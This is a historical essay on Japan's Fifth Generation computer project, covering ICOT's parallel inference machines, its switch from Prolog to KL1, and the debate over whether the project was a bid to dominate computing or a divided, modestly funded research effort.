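The plan was to build a prototype with about 1,000 processors and a speed of 100 million to 1 billion LIPS. A typical workstation of the early 1980s managed about 100,000. The target was therefore between 1,000 and 10,000 times as fast:

100,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 1,000

1,000,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 10,000

A thousand processors, each as fast as a workstation, would just reach the lower figure if they wasted no time, but processors that share a job have to wait for each other's results. To reach the upper figure, each processor would have to be at least ten times as fast as a workstation.

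David Warren, who wrote the first Prolog compiler, gives figures that make the target look even harder. In *Evaluation of the FGCS Project*, he puts the best Prolog speed at the time of the announcement at only 40,000 LIPS, which would make the target 2,500 to 25,000 times as fast. He adds that large parallel machines hardly existed then.

### The inference machines

ICOT began with a single-processor workstation, the Personal Sequential Inference machine (PSI). It ran a version of Prolog directly in its hardware, and its operating system was written in an extended Prolog. Fuchi said the project used about 500 PSIs, including later versions. Other Japanese laboratories had them, but according to Cusumano, few researchers outside ICOT's projects seemed to use them.

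The engineers then linked PSI processors together in a parallel machine called Multi-PSI, which they showed in 1988. In the final stage they built five models of a Parallel Inference Machine (PIM), each with a different internal design. The PIM/p model had 512 processors and the PIM/m had 256. The processor also shrank, from more than ten circuit boards in the first PSI to one in the PIMs.

By June 1992 ICOT had reached, or very nearly reached, the bottom of its target range, 100 million LIPS. Warren credits it with more than that and Bibel agrees that it met the target, but Kahaner's report on that month's final conference, in Yamamoto and Barron's bulletin, describes the latest machine as only "on the verge" of that speed. Across 512 processors, 100 million LIPS is about 195,000 LIPS per processor, roughly twice the speed of an early-1980s workstation. ICOT had planned to use twice as many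 processors.

The machines fell short of the upper target by a factor of about ten. Furukawa expected a large machine to reach a billion LIPS around 2000, if chips kept improving at their usual pace. Kahaner doubted whether real applications could sustain the speeds ICOT measured. The figures are also not quite comparable with those for Prolog, because ICOT had switched to a language in which each inference does somewhat less work. Even allowing for this, Warren considered the speed remarkable, at more than a thousand times what Prolog had reached ten years earlier.

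### What ICOT gave up for parallelism

ICOT changed languages because backtracking is awkward on a parallel machine. Suppose one processor has chosen Sendai as the next stop and others have started working out hotels and fares there. If the first processor then backtracks and chooses Nagoya, the others have to find and undo everything that depended on Sendai. Keeping track of these dependencies across hundreds of processors is very complicated.

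Ehud Shapiro, a computer scientist visiting ICOT in 1982, designed a parallel language called Concurrent Prolog. He left out backtracking to make the language simpler to implement (Körner, Leuschel et al., 2022, *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond*). Kazunori Ueda at ICOT then developed a simpler language of the same kind, Guarded Horn Clauses (GHC), and ICOT built its main language, KL1, around GHC.

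A rule in KL1 starts with a guard, usually a simple test. When several rules match a question, the system picks one whose guard succeeds and permanently drops the others. This is called committed choice. It works well for an operating system, since a computer cannot take back a document it has already sent to the printer, but poorly for searching. In the airline example, a KL1 program could commit to the flight to Sendai, find no onward flight and give up, even though there is a route through Nagoya. To prevent this, the programmer has to write the search explicitly, for instance by listing all flights out of Tokyo and following each one.

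Losing Prolog's search took away much of what had made logic attractive for AI. Körner and colleagues think the move away from Prolog arguably reduced the project's impact. The word "kernel" in KL1's full name, Kernel Language 1, suggests that its designers hoped to restore the search later, but KL1 stayed basically the same to the end. Researchers outside Japan, including groups in Sweden and Texas, did most of the work on running Prolog itself in parallel.

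Warren also objected that KL1 programmers had to specify the parallelism themselves, whereas the original hope had been that the computer would find it. This takes so much work that people will only do it for problems that need an enormous amount of computing. But for those problems, Warren argued, a sensible programmer would start by writing the fastest possible ordinary program in a low-level language. Logic programming therefore had least to offer in the cases where writing parallel code by hand made sense. He thought a language could have combined Prolog's search with KL1's features. His own group at Bristol had built one, which gave him a stake in the argument.

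ICOT's leaders saw the switch very differently. Furukawa called GHC the most important achievement for the project's success, because KL1 let one set of engineers build machines to run it while another wrote software in it. This probably mattered a great deal in a project spread over eight firms with staff who kept changing. Bibel conceded that KL1 was not a pure logic language but thought it the best compromise available at the time. They may be right that ICOT could not have finished a parallel computer and its operating system in ten years using full Prolog. Even so, KL1 was good for writing parallel systems but less convenient for AI.

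### Overtaken by ordinary processors

ICOT's engineers designed their processors for logic programs, which gave them an advantage at first. But these processors took years to design and build, while commercial chips kept getting faster. Warren reported that by 1992, advanced RISC processors (general-purpose chips with a small set of simple, fast instructions) ran Prolog and KL1-style languages at least as fast as the PSI. He thought commercial parallel computers might come close to the PIMs if someone adapted ICOT's software to them.

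It isn't clear how much advantage the special hardware gave, even at its best. Clark (1992), in *FGCS Project Evaluation Report*, noted that ICOT had yet to compare the PIMs with standard machines, and asked whether it had needed to build five of them. Fuchi answered that each design was a research subject in itself. ICOT may also have built five partly to give several manufacturers something to build.

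Bibel accepted that general-purpose machines had caught up by the time a specialised machine was ready, but was convinced that dedicated hardware would win in the long run, especially for logic programming. This hasn't happened. Hewitt (2009), in *A historical perspective on developing foundations for iInfo information systems*, adds that parallel machines of the time lost speed because their processors were slow to exchange messages. He also blames logic programming for being wordy and inefficient, though he had long promoted a rival approach based on message passing.

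The project's planning made it harder to respond to any of this. Warren thought MITI had put basic research into a framework meant for industrial development, with stages, milestones and machines to deliver, all fixed well in advance. The plan was not completely rigid, since ICOT changed its programming language early on and its hardware was one or two years behind schedule in 1989. But ICOT never seriously reconsidered building its own machines, so anyone who wanted to use its main software needed a computer that hardly anyone outside Japan had.

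### AI moves elsewhere

Meanwhile, AI research was moving away from logic. An American panel that reviewed the project in 1987 praised its software engineering but worried about its reliance on logic programming. According to Cusumano's summary of the review, ICOT was not directly addressing work in LISP, the language many AI researchers preferred, or neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following written rules. Japanese companies were pursuing both in their own laboratories. Expert systems were also harder to spread than people had hoped, because developers had no established way to build them.

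ICOT spent most of its effort on more basic problems. *The Japanese National Fifth Generation Project* (Feigenbaum and Shrobe, 1993) describes its focus as languages and programming methods, supported by special hardware. Kahaner wrote that by 1992, many people thought logic programming would have a smaller role than they had once expected. MITI went on to fund research on neural networks, which today's leading AI systems are built on.

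Fuchi was right that computing would become parallel, but he expected people to use it for logical inference. In his 1992 speech he said that software might not be much of a problem for scientific supercomputers, as long as they only did scaled-up matrix calculations, and that the hard problems would be those with complicated structures. Neural networks run largely on matrix calculations, which recent special-purpose AI chips are designed to speed up.

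### How outsiders judged the results

In June 1992, during its final conference, ICOT invited foreign researchers to a closed workshop to evaluate the project. Fuchi himself chaired the workshop. The *Proceedings of the FGCS Project Evaluation Workshop* contain fifteen reports and some special remarks. Many of the evaluators specialized in logic programming, a field that had gained a lot from the project. In *Report* (1992), Shapiro jokingly called them the "Logic Programming Mafia", and described the workshop as psychological warfare to persuade two MITI officials to keep ICOT open. Bibel, who judged the project an outstanding success, admitted that his sympathy for it might bias him.

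Their praise therefore deserves some caution, and their criticisms probably count for more. Most speakers admired GHC and PIMOS, the parallel operating system that ICOT wrote in KL1. Most also thought the hardware had less long-term importance, and some said investing so much in it had been a mistake. Shapiro concluded that ICOT had met its technological goals and shown its approach to be practical, but not clearly superior to others. He blamed this partly on the applications, which were written by ICOT's own researchers rather than by people who needed them.

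ICOT demonstrated a variety of applications, including programs for laying out chips, comparing proteins, reasoning about legal cases and proving theorems. Some ran nearly twice as fast when the number of processors doubled, which is hard to achieve with such irregular problems. But Kahaner called them small prototypes and thought ICOT should perhaps have concentrated on a few large ones. Warren wanted to know whether they outperformed the best conventional programs that took a similar effort to write, but nobody had tested this. Bibel claimed that logic made software production orders of magnitude faster. He based this mainly on how much software ICOT had written in about two and a half years, without a direct comparison. ICOT made a similar claim, that KL1 made parallel programs quick to develop. Clark, who had helped invent the family of languages KL1 belongs to, believed this but warned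 that the outside world would consider it unproven.

The effect on industry was small. Kahaner reports that when he and others repeatedly asked Japanese industrial officials what the project had done for their companies, the polite answer was "not much". Bibel put the economic impact so far at "probably close to zero", though he thought it unreasonable to expect more from basic research so soon. Fuchi estimated that the technology needed another five years to mature. MITI decided to give away more than 70 of ICOT's programs for unrestricted use, and the follow-on project adapted KL1 to ordinary Unix computers. By then the firms had shown that they did not want to make products from ICOT's hardware.

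The project did more for research than for products. PIMOS, at about 133,000 lines of code, showed that a language derived from logic could run a whole parallel computer, which many people had doubted. Warren judged ICOT's research as good as that of the leading comparable institutes in America and Europe. Kahaner, who was less committed to logic programming, reported that most Western visitors to the final conference were more impressed than they had expected. Everyone he spoke to agreed that the project had greatly strengthened Japanese computer science, which had a low standing abroad when the project began. Treleaven, in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, thought the project's main effect outside Japan was on how governments organised research.

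Much of this benefit came from the researchers the firms had lent. Warren considered the arrangement a handicap because most of the staff left after about three years and, as he understood it, ICOT could not choose most of them. Tarui had been able to pick many of his researchers for the VLSI laboratory. But Odagiri, Nakamura and Shibuya (1997), in *Research Consortia as a Vehicle for Basic Research*, think a temporary institute with borrowed staff was an effective solution for Japan, where researchers seldom changed employers. Both views may be right, since staff turnover can slow a laboratory's own work while spreading what people learn there.

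A common reason for joint research is that each company has skills the others lack. Odagiri and colleagues found that this may have mattered less at ICOT than in the VLSI consortium. That is plausible, since Hitachi, Fujitsu and Toshiba each brought years of work on electron-beam machines to the consortium, whereas hardly any Japanese company had experience with logic programming in 1982. They thought ICOT's most important contribution was to help new knowledge spread, but they doubted that ICOT could serve as a model for later projects.

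## The case that Japan was bidding to dominate computing

By 1992 it was clear that hardly anyone wanted to buy ICOT's machines, but in 1982 foreign observers had only the plans for them. They also knew that the VLSI consortium had finished on schedule and that Japanese firms had taken a large share of the memory chip market. Many concluded that Japan was about to do in computers what it had already done in steel and cars.

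No single author set out the whole argument, but their versions combine into five premises:

1. MITI had chosen steel, cars and memory chips for growth, and Japanese firms had gone on to beat American competitors in all three.
2. Pooling saved Japanese firms from paying several times over for the same research.
3. Whoever led in chips would come to lead in the machines that contained them.
4. MITI had now chosen computers and artificial intelligence.
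5. A lead in computers would carry military weight.

The claim that MITI had chosen computers and AI is about Japan's intentions, and supporters based it on the ministry's published plans. The other premises are about what Japan could do, and supporters based most of them on the record of Japanese industry. They based the military premise on how much American forces already depended on commercial electronics.

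People who accepted these premises differed widely in how strong a conclusion they drew. One of the most detailed early versions of the case is the House Ways and Means Subcommittee on Trade's *High Technology and Japanese Industrial Policy* (1980). The State Department had commissioned it from Julian Gresser, a visiting professor at Harvard Law School, and the committee printed it without formally approving it. Gresser wanted the United States to have its own industrial policy, but he saw no evidence that a foreign takeover was imminent.

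The boldest version of this case is *The fifth generation*, a 1983 book by Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist who had pioneered expert systems, and Pamela McCorduck, a writer on AI. They predicted that AI would give Japan "unequivocal advantage over the rest of the world", perhaps by the mid-1990s. A computer magazine published long excerpts from the book in 1984.

### The record in other industries

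In Gresser's account, the Japanese government concentrated on coal, steel and fertiliser in the decade after the war. From about 1955 it moved on to petrochemicals, heavy machinery and cars, which it helped with special loans and tax credits. Steel output rose from 9.4 million tons in 1955 to about 92 million in 1970. After the oil crisis of the 1970s, officials turned to what they called knowledge-intensive industries, with electronics at the centre. The magazine Creative Computing (1984) listed shipbuilding, steel, textiles, consumer electronics and cars as American industries that foreign competitors had won.

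Subsidies alone don't adequately explain how a ministry's choice could have brought about these successes. By Gresser's figures, subsidies to the whole information industry totaled about 147 billion yen ($551 million) from fiscal 1971 through 1979, much less than IBM spent on research in 1974 alone. He called the subsidies relatively modest and thought it too easy to credit them with the industry's success.

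The more convincing explanation involves cheap capital and a protected home market. Chips get much cheaper to make as factories gain experience. According to Gresser, the price of a single electronic function on a chip fell from $50 in the mid-1960s to less than a twentieth of a cent by 1980. Firms therefore often set prices based on the costs they expect to have later. This benefits customers but leaves a chip's inventor with little profit to fund the next one. Gresser argued that Japanese firms could withstand this better than American ones because subsidies, tax breaks and easy credit offset some of the losses. If foreigners could hardly sell in Japan, the firms could also build up production at home before exporting.

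American chipmakers made much the same case. Their trade body, the Semiconductor Industry Association, complained that their share of the Japanese market had never stayed above 12% for long, even after Japan lifted its formal import barriers. According to a paper from the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, the association wanted the American government to announce that it would not let foreign targeting undermine the country's lead in chips. Because the industry was asking for government help, it had a reason to make targeting look powerful. Congress took the complaint seriously, and in October 1983 the House trade subcommittee received the first part of an official investigation, *Foreign Industrial Targeting and Its Effects on U.S. Industries* (Suomela, Cunningham and colleagues, 1983), which was about Japan.

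Video recorders were a striking example. In the *Electronics Technology* chapter of its 1983 report *International Competitiveness in Electronics*, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress, noted that the American company Ampex had pioneered videotape recording. But Japanese firms had developed the home version, and by then they made about 95% of the world's video cassette recorders. This was strong evidence that Japanese companies were good at turning an American invention into a mass product, but weaker evidence that MITI could pick winners, since the ministry had left consumer-electronics firms such as Sony out of the VLSI consortium.

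The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, called the whole story of MITI's success a "super myth". The usual list of successes was certainly selective. GAO's 1982 case studies of Japanese policy also covered textiles, where the government was trying to cope with a long decline.

### One pooled effort against many small firms

MITI's reasons for grouping the computer makers supported the claim that pooling saved money. By 1969 six companies were making similar machines for a home market a fraction of the size of the American one. According to Gresser, officials concluded that the firms could not compete abroad this way, however much the state helped them. If they shared the basic work, each could spend more on its own products. The VLSI consortium then seemed to show that pooling worked.

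The American chip industry looked weak by comparison. Japan's main chipmakers also made computers and telecommunications equipment, and each had close ties to large banks, which often encouraged their clients to expand. The chipmakers' big corporate shareholders put up with low profits for long periods. Many of the smaller American chipmakers were short of money by 1980, and many firms had trouble finding experienced engineers. Fairchild, one of the two companies that had developed the integrated circuit, now belonged to a French firm. In 1989 the MIT Commission on Industrial Productivity, a panel of MIT faculty, still made this case in *Made in America*, calling the American chip industry too fragmented.

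The main objection at the time was that the Japanese firms did not really work together. Fujitsu and Hitachi had agreed in the 1970s to divide a range of mainframes, taking two models each. The arrangement collapsed when Fujitsu announced an extra model and Hitachi retaliated with two of its own. Gresser reported this himself but still thought MITI's policies had eventually prevailed.

### From chips to computers

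Memory chips were a small part of computing, so the case depended on success there spreading to the rest. Gresser based his reason for expecting this on the German dye industry, which was small and imitative in the late 1860s but had half the world market barely a decade later and about 90% by 1900. He argued that firms with this much control over a core technology could influence the price, design and timing of everything that depended on it, and even which new industries appeared.

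Gresser thought IBM had shown similar power in 1964, when its standard connections for System/360 created a business in compatible equipment. But he also wrote that Japan had designed its industrial policies precisely to escape this kind of foreign control. If so, the comparison supports a defensive reading of Japan's motives at least as well as an aggressive one. Gresser also dated the end of German dominance to 1914.

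OTA gave a more ordinary economic reason. The cost of computers was falling in parallel with the cost of chips. The first firm to sell a new chip could win customers before its rivals had anything similar. If its design became the standard, the firm might also get a head start on the next generation. Gresser added that a company such as NEC could supply most of its own parts, so winning American customers for its telephone equipment would also lead it to make more chips.

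The most concrete evidence came from supercomputers. Two American companies, including Cray, the leading American manufacturer, told a subcommittee of FCCSET, a council that coordinated federal research agencies, that they had trouble getting fast enough chips from American suppliers. A large fraction of the chips in a Cray were Japanese, and most of those came from Fujitsu, which was likely to become Cray's main foreign competitor.

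Both companies claimed to have some evidence that Japanese firms held back their latest chips until they had met their own needs. American manufacturers might then have to use chips with half the performance or less. A lead in chips could plausibly become a lead in computers this way. But the evidence came from companies with a grievance, and Cray's own success showed that a firm could lead in computers while buying its chips from a rival.

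Sceptics could also point out that computers need software, in which the United States was well ahead, and loyal customers. Imports from Japan, not counting parts, met less than 1% of American demand for computers in 1978. In August 1984 another article in Creative Computing argued that Japanese firms were "rapidly closing the gap" even in software. It cited Fujitsu, which had spent half its 1983 research budget on software and opened a software factory with 1,300 programmers. But most of this effort went into better ways of producing software, not new kinds of product. Catching up this way would take a long time, because customers who had spent years building programs for IBM machines had little reason to switch.

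### The Fifth Generation as a way around IBM

The Fifth Generation project seemed to offer Japan a way around this software barrier. According to KubeDojo's *The Japanese Threat*, an unsigned online history, OTA warned in 1983 that AI might make this possible. If people could ask a computer questions in ordinary language and it could reason out the answers from stored knowledge, their old programs would matter less, and Japanese firms would no longer have to beat IBM at conventional computing. OTA acknowledged that American companies still had a far larger share of the world market, but this was why a new kind of computer looked so threatening.

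Feigenbaum and McCorduck thought such machines were within reach. They compared AI in the early 1980s with cars in 1890, when the technology existed but craftsmen still built each car by hand. Expert systems already matched human specialists at some tasks. They argued that the Japanese would do for these programs what Henry Ford had done for the car.

Feigenbaum and McCorduck expected the benefits of the new computers to spread through the whole economy. Engineers, managers and other professionals would become many times more productive, and Japanese companies could dominate markets for ordinary products by putting more knowledge into their design. They thought a small lead in AI could grow into a decisive one this way, and that even partial success would put Japan far ahead in the world's information business.

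Some of their evidence for Japan's ability was very general, such as the country's newspaper circulation and its schoolchildren's results in mathematics. They also visited ICOT in August 1982, where they found forty researchers at long tables, with a couple of Apple IIs, a few minicomputers and four terminals connected to a remote American computer. They admitted that it did not look like the start of a revolution, but they were deeply impressed by the staff and especially by Fuchi. He had resigned from a secure government post to run the research and, they wrote, had chosen most of the researchers himself.

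On the same visit, Feigenbaum and McCorduck found evidence against their forecast. A minority of the researchers came from firms that thought the project would embarrass Japan and had sent people "only under duress from MITI". Feigenbaum and McCorduck treated this mainly as a morale problem. I think it mattered more than that, because their forecast assumed that industry would pay. They reported that the government planned to spend about $450 million over the decade and that firms were expected to match or even double this. At the exchange rate Sakakibara used for the VLSI consortium, the government's share alone would have been about 109 billion yen. The government eventually spent half that, and the firms declined to contribute.

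Buzbee, Ewald and Worlton (1982) made a more cautious forecast in *Japanese supercomputer technology*, published in *Science* that December. They discussed the Fifth Generation project together with a separate MITI project to build fast scientific computers, and wrote that success "appears likely". Their article drew on visits to Japanese manufacturers in February 1982 by scientists from Los Alamos and Livermore, the American nuclear weapons laboratories. The visitors could judge the companies' conventional machines, but they can't have learned much about progress on the Fifth Generation, because ICOT didn't open until April.

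The laboratories had a stake in the matter because they needed ever faster computers and depended on federal money to buy them. But the visitors had also gone to tell the Japanese companies what machines the US Department of Energy wanted, so as potential customers they would have gained from Japanese success too. Feigenbaum and McCorduck had a more direct interest, since the national plan they urged the United States to adopt at once would have meant more money for Feigenbaum's field.

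The two authors acknowledged that many American observers doubted the project could succeed. Japan's record did little to settle these doubts, because in steel, cars and memory chips its firms had improved products that already existed. Nobody had built a Fifth Generation computer, and expert systems fell far short of the machines MITI had described.

### What MITI said it wanted

Evidence of Japan's intentions was easier to find because MITI published its plans. In August 1979 the ministry released a long-range "vision" for the 1980s, which Gresser called essentially a master plan with the computer as its key. MITI expected the computer industry to grow quickly, cut costs in ailing industries such as shipping, and support new ones such as robotics and aerospace. The overriding aim was economic and energy security, which for Japanese planners meant steady supplies of raw materials and access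 to foreign markets.

Gresser predicted that the new industries would soon establish Japan's "preeminence in the changing international economic order". This was his own forecast, not a goal he quoted from MITI. He warned against reading the vision as a rigid plan or even a consensus. The Ministry of Finance had already objected to parts of it, and he thought it was meant to speed up market forces, not replace them.

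The Fifth Generation plans of 1981 used stronger language, promising that the project would give Japan "bargaining power" and presenting investment in such technology as the duty of an economic power. Feigenbaum and McCorduck took this to mean that Japan wanted leverage over all kinds of industries, at home and abroad. One phrase is weak evidence for so broad an aim. Japanese computer makers had needed IBM's patents since 1960, which gave them an ordinary reason to want technology they could offer in exchange.

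Feigenbaum and McCorduck conclude that Japan was bidding to dominate computing, but the motives they describe are more defensive. Japan had 110 million people on less land than Montana, with hardly any natural resources, so it had to keep its exports competitive. Its researchers also wanted to prove that they could invent, not just copy. These are good reasons to want a strong computer industry, but they don't show that Japan wanted to keep other countries from having one.

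A story about Fujitsu is perhaps better evidence of a long-term strategy. Gresser reports some evidence that the company could have broken into the American market in the early 1970s but that MITI discouraged it. Officials apparently feared that an early success would lead the United States to demand that Japan open its market before the rest of its industry was ready. If the story is true, MITI was willing to hold back Japan's strongest computer maker so that the whole industry could advance later. But a ministry mainly concerned with protecting its home market might have done the same.

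### Military dependence

American forces used chips and computers in radar, missile guidance and encryption, and commercial products were sometimes ahead of military ones. Gresser cited an IBM disk drive that came out before the military version. He thought Japan might therefore control the development of some advanced military hardware just by leading in civilian electronics.

He also worried that an ally might one day refuse to sell such technology to the United States. He admitted there was little historical evidence of this, but the United States regularly restricted its own exports to Japan and Europe, and he saw no reason to expect its allies to be more trusting. The dispute over the VLSI consortium's patents, which foreign companies could not license at first, looked to him like an early sign of trouble.

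Buzbee and colleagues had a similar concern about supercomputers. They wrote that if the Japanese projects succeeded, advanced economic and military research in the United States might come to depend on foreign machines. In 1987, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, raised the same concern about chips.

These warnings were about American dependence and would hold even if Japan had no military aims. The passages that Feigenbaum and McCorduck quote from the Japanese plans are about productivity, translation and the spread of knowledge, and none mentions weapons. Gresser allowed that Japanese leadership in some military technology might be no cause for alarm, though the United States would have to adjust to it.

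A supplier that others depend on also has much less than a decisive advantage. To gain one, Japan would have had to stay ahead while everyone else tried to catch up, and Feigenbaum and McCorduck gave little reason to expect that it would. By their own account, the United States had pioneered the underlying technology, and Britain and France were already drawing up plans in response to Japan's.

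## The case that the consortia were divided, small or meant as open research

The argument that Japan was bidding to dominate computing rested on two assumptions, that MITI and the electronics firms could act as one and that they were after markets. Some critics disputed the first, holding that the consortia were much weaker than they looked from abroad because the firms shared little and the state paid little. Others disputed the second, holding that the Fifth Generation project was basic research for the whole world and had never been about markets. A reader can accept either view without the other, because firms that refuse to cooperate may still want to take over a market, and a laboratory whose members work well together may publish everything it learns.

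### Firms and ministries at odds

The best-known case that the cooperation was weak is Scott Callon's *Divided Sun* (1995), a history of MITI's consortia from 1975 to 1993. Callon, a market strategist at a securities firm in Tokyo, interviewed about 100 Japanese researchers, managers and officials. He found MITI in conflict with other ministries and with the companies, and the companies in conflict with each other. He concluded that in many cases the elaborate arrangements for cooperation were a public show that hid fierce competition.

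Callon studied four projects: the VLSI consortium, the Fifth Generation, MITI's project to build fast scientific computers, and TRON, an attempt at a Japanese design for personal computers. For the scientific computer project, engineers from NEC and Hitachi came to work at a Fujitsu laboratory. According to MIT Technology Review's *Questioning Japan's Miracle* (1997), a review of Callon's book, Fujitsu banned them from the bus to the railway station in case they overheard its secrets, and told them to stay in their rooms unless they needed the bathroom. The bigger problem was that Fujitsu was unwilling to give the other two firms detailed information about one of its existing products, which the joint work required.

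Callon judges the VLSI consortium the best of the four, a partial success. He argues that the firms were willing to overlook their differences because they were in financial trouble and afraid of IBM just when MITI offered them large subsidies. By the 1980s they had caught up, and their most dangerous competitors were each other. If he is right, foreign observers were wrong to treat the consortium's record as a guide to the next project, because the conditions that had made the firms cooperate disappeared as they succeeded.

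The ministries did not cooperate much better. According to Saxonhouse's *What's All This About Japanese Technology Policy?*, MITI wanted university professors to play a large part in the Fifth Generation project because Japan had few trained computer scientists. The Ministry of Education refused. It discouraged staff at the elite public universities from working on projects it did not fund, and it thought this project was academic work that it should be running itself. Saxonhouse adds that no professor of any stature ever took part directly. He must mean in the research, since Tohru Moto-oka of Tokyo University was the project's titular head.

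Callon also offers a reason why ICOT kept building its own machines after ordinary computers had overtaken them. The companies wanted to move the research to Unix workstations, general-purpose computers made from standard parts. But MITI had to answer to the Ministry of Finance, which, Callon writes, wanted to see "something in metal" for its money, so MITI needed a special AI computer rather than better software for a workstation that anyone could buy.

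Saxonhouse goes further and questions whether pooling saved the firms any work. In most of MITI's joint projects, each company did its research in its own labs and sent the others its results. A company could seldom use those results unless its own team was working on the same subject, in which case the firms were still duplicating each other's research. He makes a similar complaint about the Fifth Generation, where each manufacturer insisted on building its own experimental computer. He says the machines' software was incompatible too, which is hard to reconcile with the fact that engineers designed them to run a common language, KL1.

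A reviewer in *MIT Technology Review* objected that Callon's *Divided Sun* treats the failure of a few high-technology consortia as the failure of Japanese industrial policy in general. The reviewer thought MITI had done better with declining industries such as coal and textiles, and with simpler consumer electronics, where success did not depend on a research breakthrough. This objection does little to help the case for a Japanese bid, because that case was about the kind of advanced technology in which Callon found the most conflict.

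Callon's account of TRON makes it harder to cite him as evidence that Japan was harmless. He writes that its organisers set out to weaken Microsoft's and Intel's hold on the world's personal computers. An official project with that aim would have worsened trade disputes with the United States, so companies funded and organised TRON, and MITI kept its involvement small. The ministry was more comfortable with the Fifth Generation because such futuristic research threatened nobody's sales. Quarrels between firms limited what Japan could do, but they are not evidence that it lacked ambition. TRON also suggests that a government's most visible joint project may be a poor guide to where it hopes to win.

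### Too little money to explain much

Saxonhouse also argued that the Japanese government's support for industrial research was small. He was an economist at the University of Michigan, and he wrote for a magazine published by the Cato Institute, which tended to oppose industrial policy. But the differences he reported are large. The Japanese government financed less than 2% of the research done by private companies, while the American government financed 28.4%, or 22.3% without defence. In 1989 Japan spent at most 0.03% of its gross national product on government research meant to promote industry, and nearly five times as much on alternative energy. MITI's contribution to the VLSI consortium was at most 3% of what the electronics and communications industry spent on research in those years.

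Similar figures were available at the height of the alarm. In July 1983 Katsuro Sakoh, writing for the Heritage Foundation, reported that special government loans had supplied 2.5% of investment in Japan's machine and information industries in 1961–65, and only 0.8% in 1976–79. He also argued against the belief that MITI had chosen the industries that succeeded. From 1951 to 1972 the state's development bank gave less than 1% of its loans to iron and steel, about half as much as it gave to hotels. Car makers had successfully resisted MITI's plans to reorganise them. Petrochemicals and shipbuilding, which received much more help, ended up with too many plants and shipyards.

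How small a subsidy looks depends on what one compares it with. The state paid about 7.5 billion of the 17.5 billion yen that the VLSI consortium spent each year. If that total was two or three times what the firms could otherwise have spent on chip research, as Sakakibara estimated, they would have spent something like this on their own:

17.5 ÷ 3 ≈ 5.8 billion yen

17.5 ÷ 2 ≈ 8.8 billion yen

The subsidy looks trivial beside the research budget of a whole industry, but it was about as large as everything the five firms would have spent on chip research alone. Saxonhouse's 3% is therefore good evidence against the claim that MITI paid for the rise of Japanese electronics, but much weaker evidence against the narrower claim that MITI helped a few firms develop denser memory chips sooner.

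Saxonhouse accepts that subsidies in Japan once attracted other money too. Until the 1970s a few heavily regulated banks supplied most of the capital, and they took government support for an industry, however small, as a signal to lend to it. Financial deregulation from the late 1970s let firms raise money elsewhere, so the signal mattered less. On his account, then, the argument that the subsidies were small applies better to the Fifth Generation than to the VLSI consortium, which began in 1976.

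Saxonhouse also argues that the tax benefit to computer makers was small. They could deduct the losses they expected on machines they had to buy back from the state-backed leasing company, but even at its peak in the mid-1980s this was worth no more than 0.66% of their computer revenue. That figure excludes the separate benefit of the leasing company's cheap state loans.

Trade protection could have mattered more than any of these payments. American chipmakers argued that Japan kept foreigners out, because Japanese firms held 80% of their home market for chips but only 40% of the world market. Saxonhouse replied that American chipmakers had the same shares at home and worldwide, so by that reasoning the American market was closed too. This refutes the chipmakers' argument, but it doesn't show that the Japanese market was open in the 1970s, when the firms were building up production, because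 his figures are for 1990. He also mentions that Japanese purchases of foreign chips had recently surged.

### Research for the whole world

Nakamura and Shibuya defend the Fifth Generation project on different grounds. They argue that critics have judged it by the wrong standard, because making Japanese industry more competitive "was never the goal". In their account, the government was paying for basic research to benefit the international community. They judge the project by its influence on academic research, by what other countries gained from it, and by whether it addressed companies' tendency to underinvest in basic research because they cannot keep all the benefits. They conclude that the project succeeded and that the research it started was able to continue without government money.

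ICOT's behaviour gives this view a good deal of support. In its first year it welcomed Ehud Shapiro, whose work there led towards KL1, and let Feigenbaum and McCorduck look around. The VLSI consortium, by contrast, at first kept its patents to itself and would not let Tarui describe its laboratory abroad. The same ministry sponsored both projects and some of the same firms lent staff to both, but the firms were much more secretive about technology they expected to sell.

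ICOT's leaders were also talking about openness long before the project failed commercially. In a 1984 interview with Creative Computing, Fuchi stressed that America and other countries should help create the new generation of computers. Even Feigenbaum and McCorduck, who thought Japan was seeking an advantage over everyone else, wrote of its "longstanding casual attitude toward secrecy" in technology. They were warning against letting military technology pass to Japan, but the remark conflicts with their forecast, because a country that is casual about secrets will find it hard to keep a decisive lead.

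Japan also had a practical reason to move to basic research. Ray (1993), in *Japan's Use of Government-Sponsored Collaborative Research to Promote Its Computer Industry*, points out that earlier projects could follow "technological signposts", since American firms had already shown what to build and that people would buy it. Once Japan had caught up, it no longer had them to follow. Ray sees the Fifth Generation as an attempt to add basic research to a system that had few links with universities. He also notes that a postwar ban on defence exports had kept Japan from supporting its computer makers through military orders, as the United States did.

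But "never" is too strong, because the 1981 plans promised Japan "bargaining power". MITI also expected the computer makers to contribute, which suggests that their competitiveness was part of the aim. Saxonhouse, who had no reason to flatter the project, describes a hope that the new machines would write their own software and so remove the main weakness of Japan's computer industry. Treleaven praised the planners for collecting information from the best people worldwide, but in his account they then distributed the plan "especially to Japanese industry".

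Nakamura and Shibuya were also writing after the project had ended, when everyone knew that it had produced no commercial machines and any defender would have wanted to judge it by a different standard. Their account is therefore weak evidence of what officials had wanted in 1981, though this doesn't make their assessment of the research wrong, and several foreign evaluators had already reached a similar one in 1992. The firms also seem to have hoped for more than papers. Ray cites a Nikkei Business report from June 1992 of growing dissatisfaction among them, although they did not criticise the project openly.

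The simplest explanation is that MITI had several aims for the project. It hoped to strengthen the computer industry, and it wanted to publish original work to answer the charge that Japan lived off other countries' ideas. These aims did not conflict at first, but when the firms declined to pay, the commercial aim lost most of its backing and the research remained. Nakamura and Shibuya's account therefore fits what ICOT became better than what MITI had set out to create.

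### What sceptics could already see

Hindsight makes all of this easier to say. A better test of the alarm is what informed people wrote before the results came in.

*A View Of The Fifth Generation and Its Impact* (Warren, 1982), one of the earliest commentaries, discussed the project's significance and other people's reactions to it. In his evaluation ten years later, David Warren called Fuchi's vision clear and far-sighted, but he described the plan that MITI announced as "rather broad and fuzzy" and said some of its aims seemed grandiose. He wrote that people took some time to understand what Fuchi had in mind. Much of the early alarm was thus a reaction to the announcement, which was a poor guide to the research.

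John McCarthy named artificial intelligence and invented LISP, the language that most American AI researchers used. His *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (1983) splits the Fifth Generation project into two parts. He considered building parallel machines for logic programming straightforward engineering and had little doubt that ICOT would manage it. He was much more doubtful that ICOT could make intelligent processing of knowledge the main use of computers, because that required scientific discoveries that nobody could schedule.

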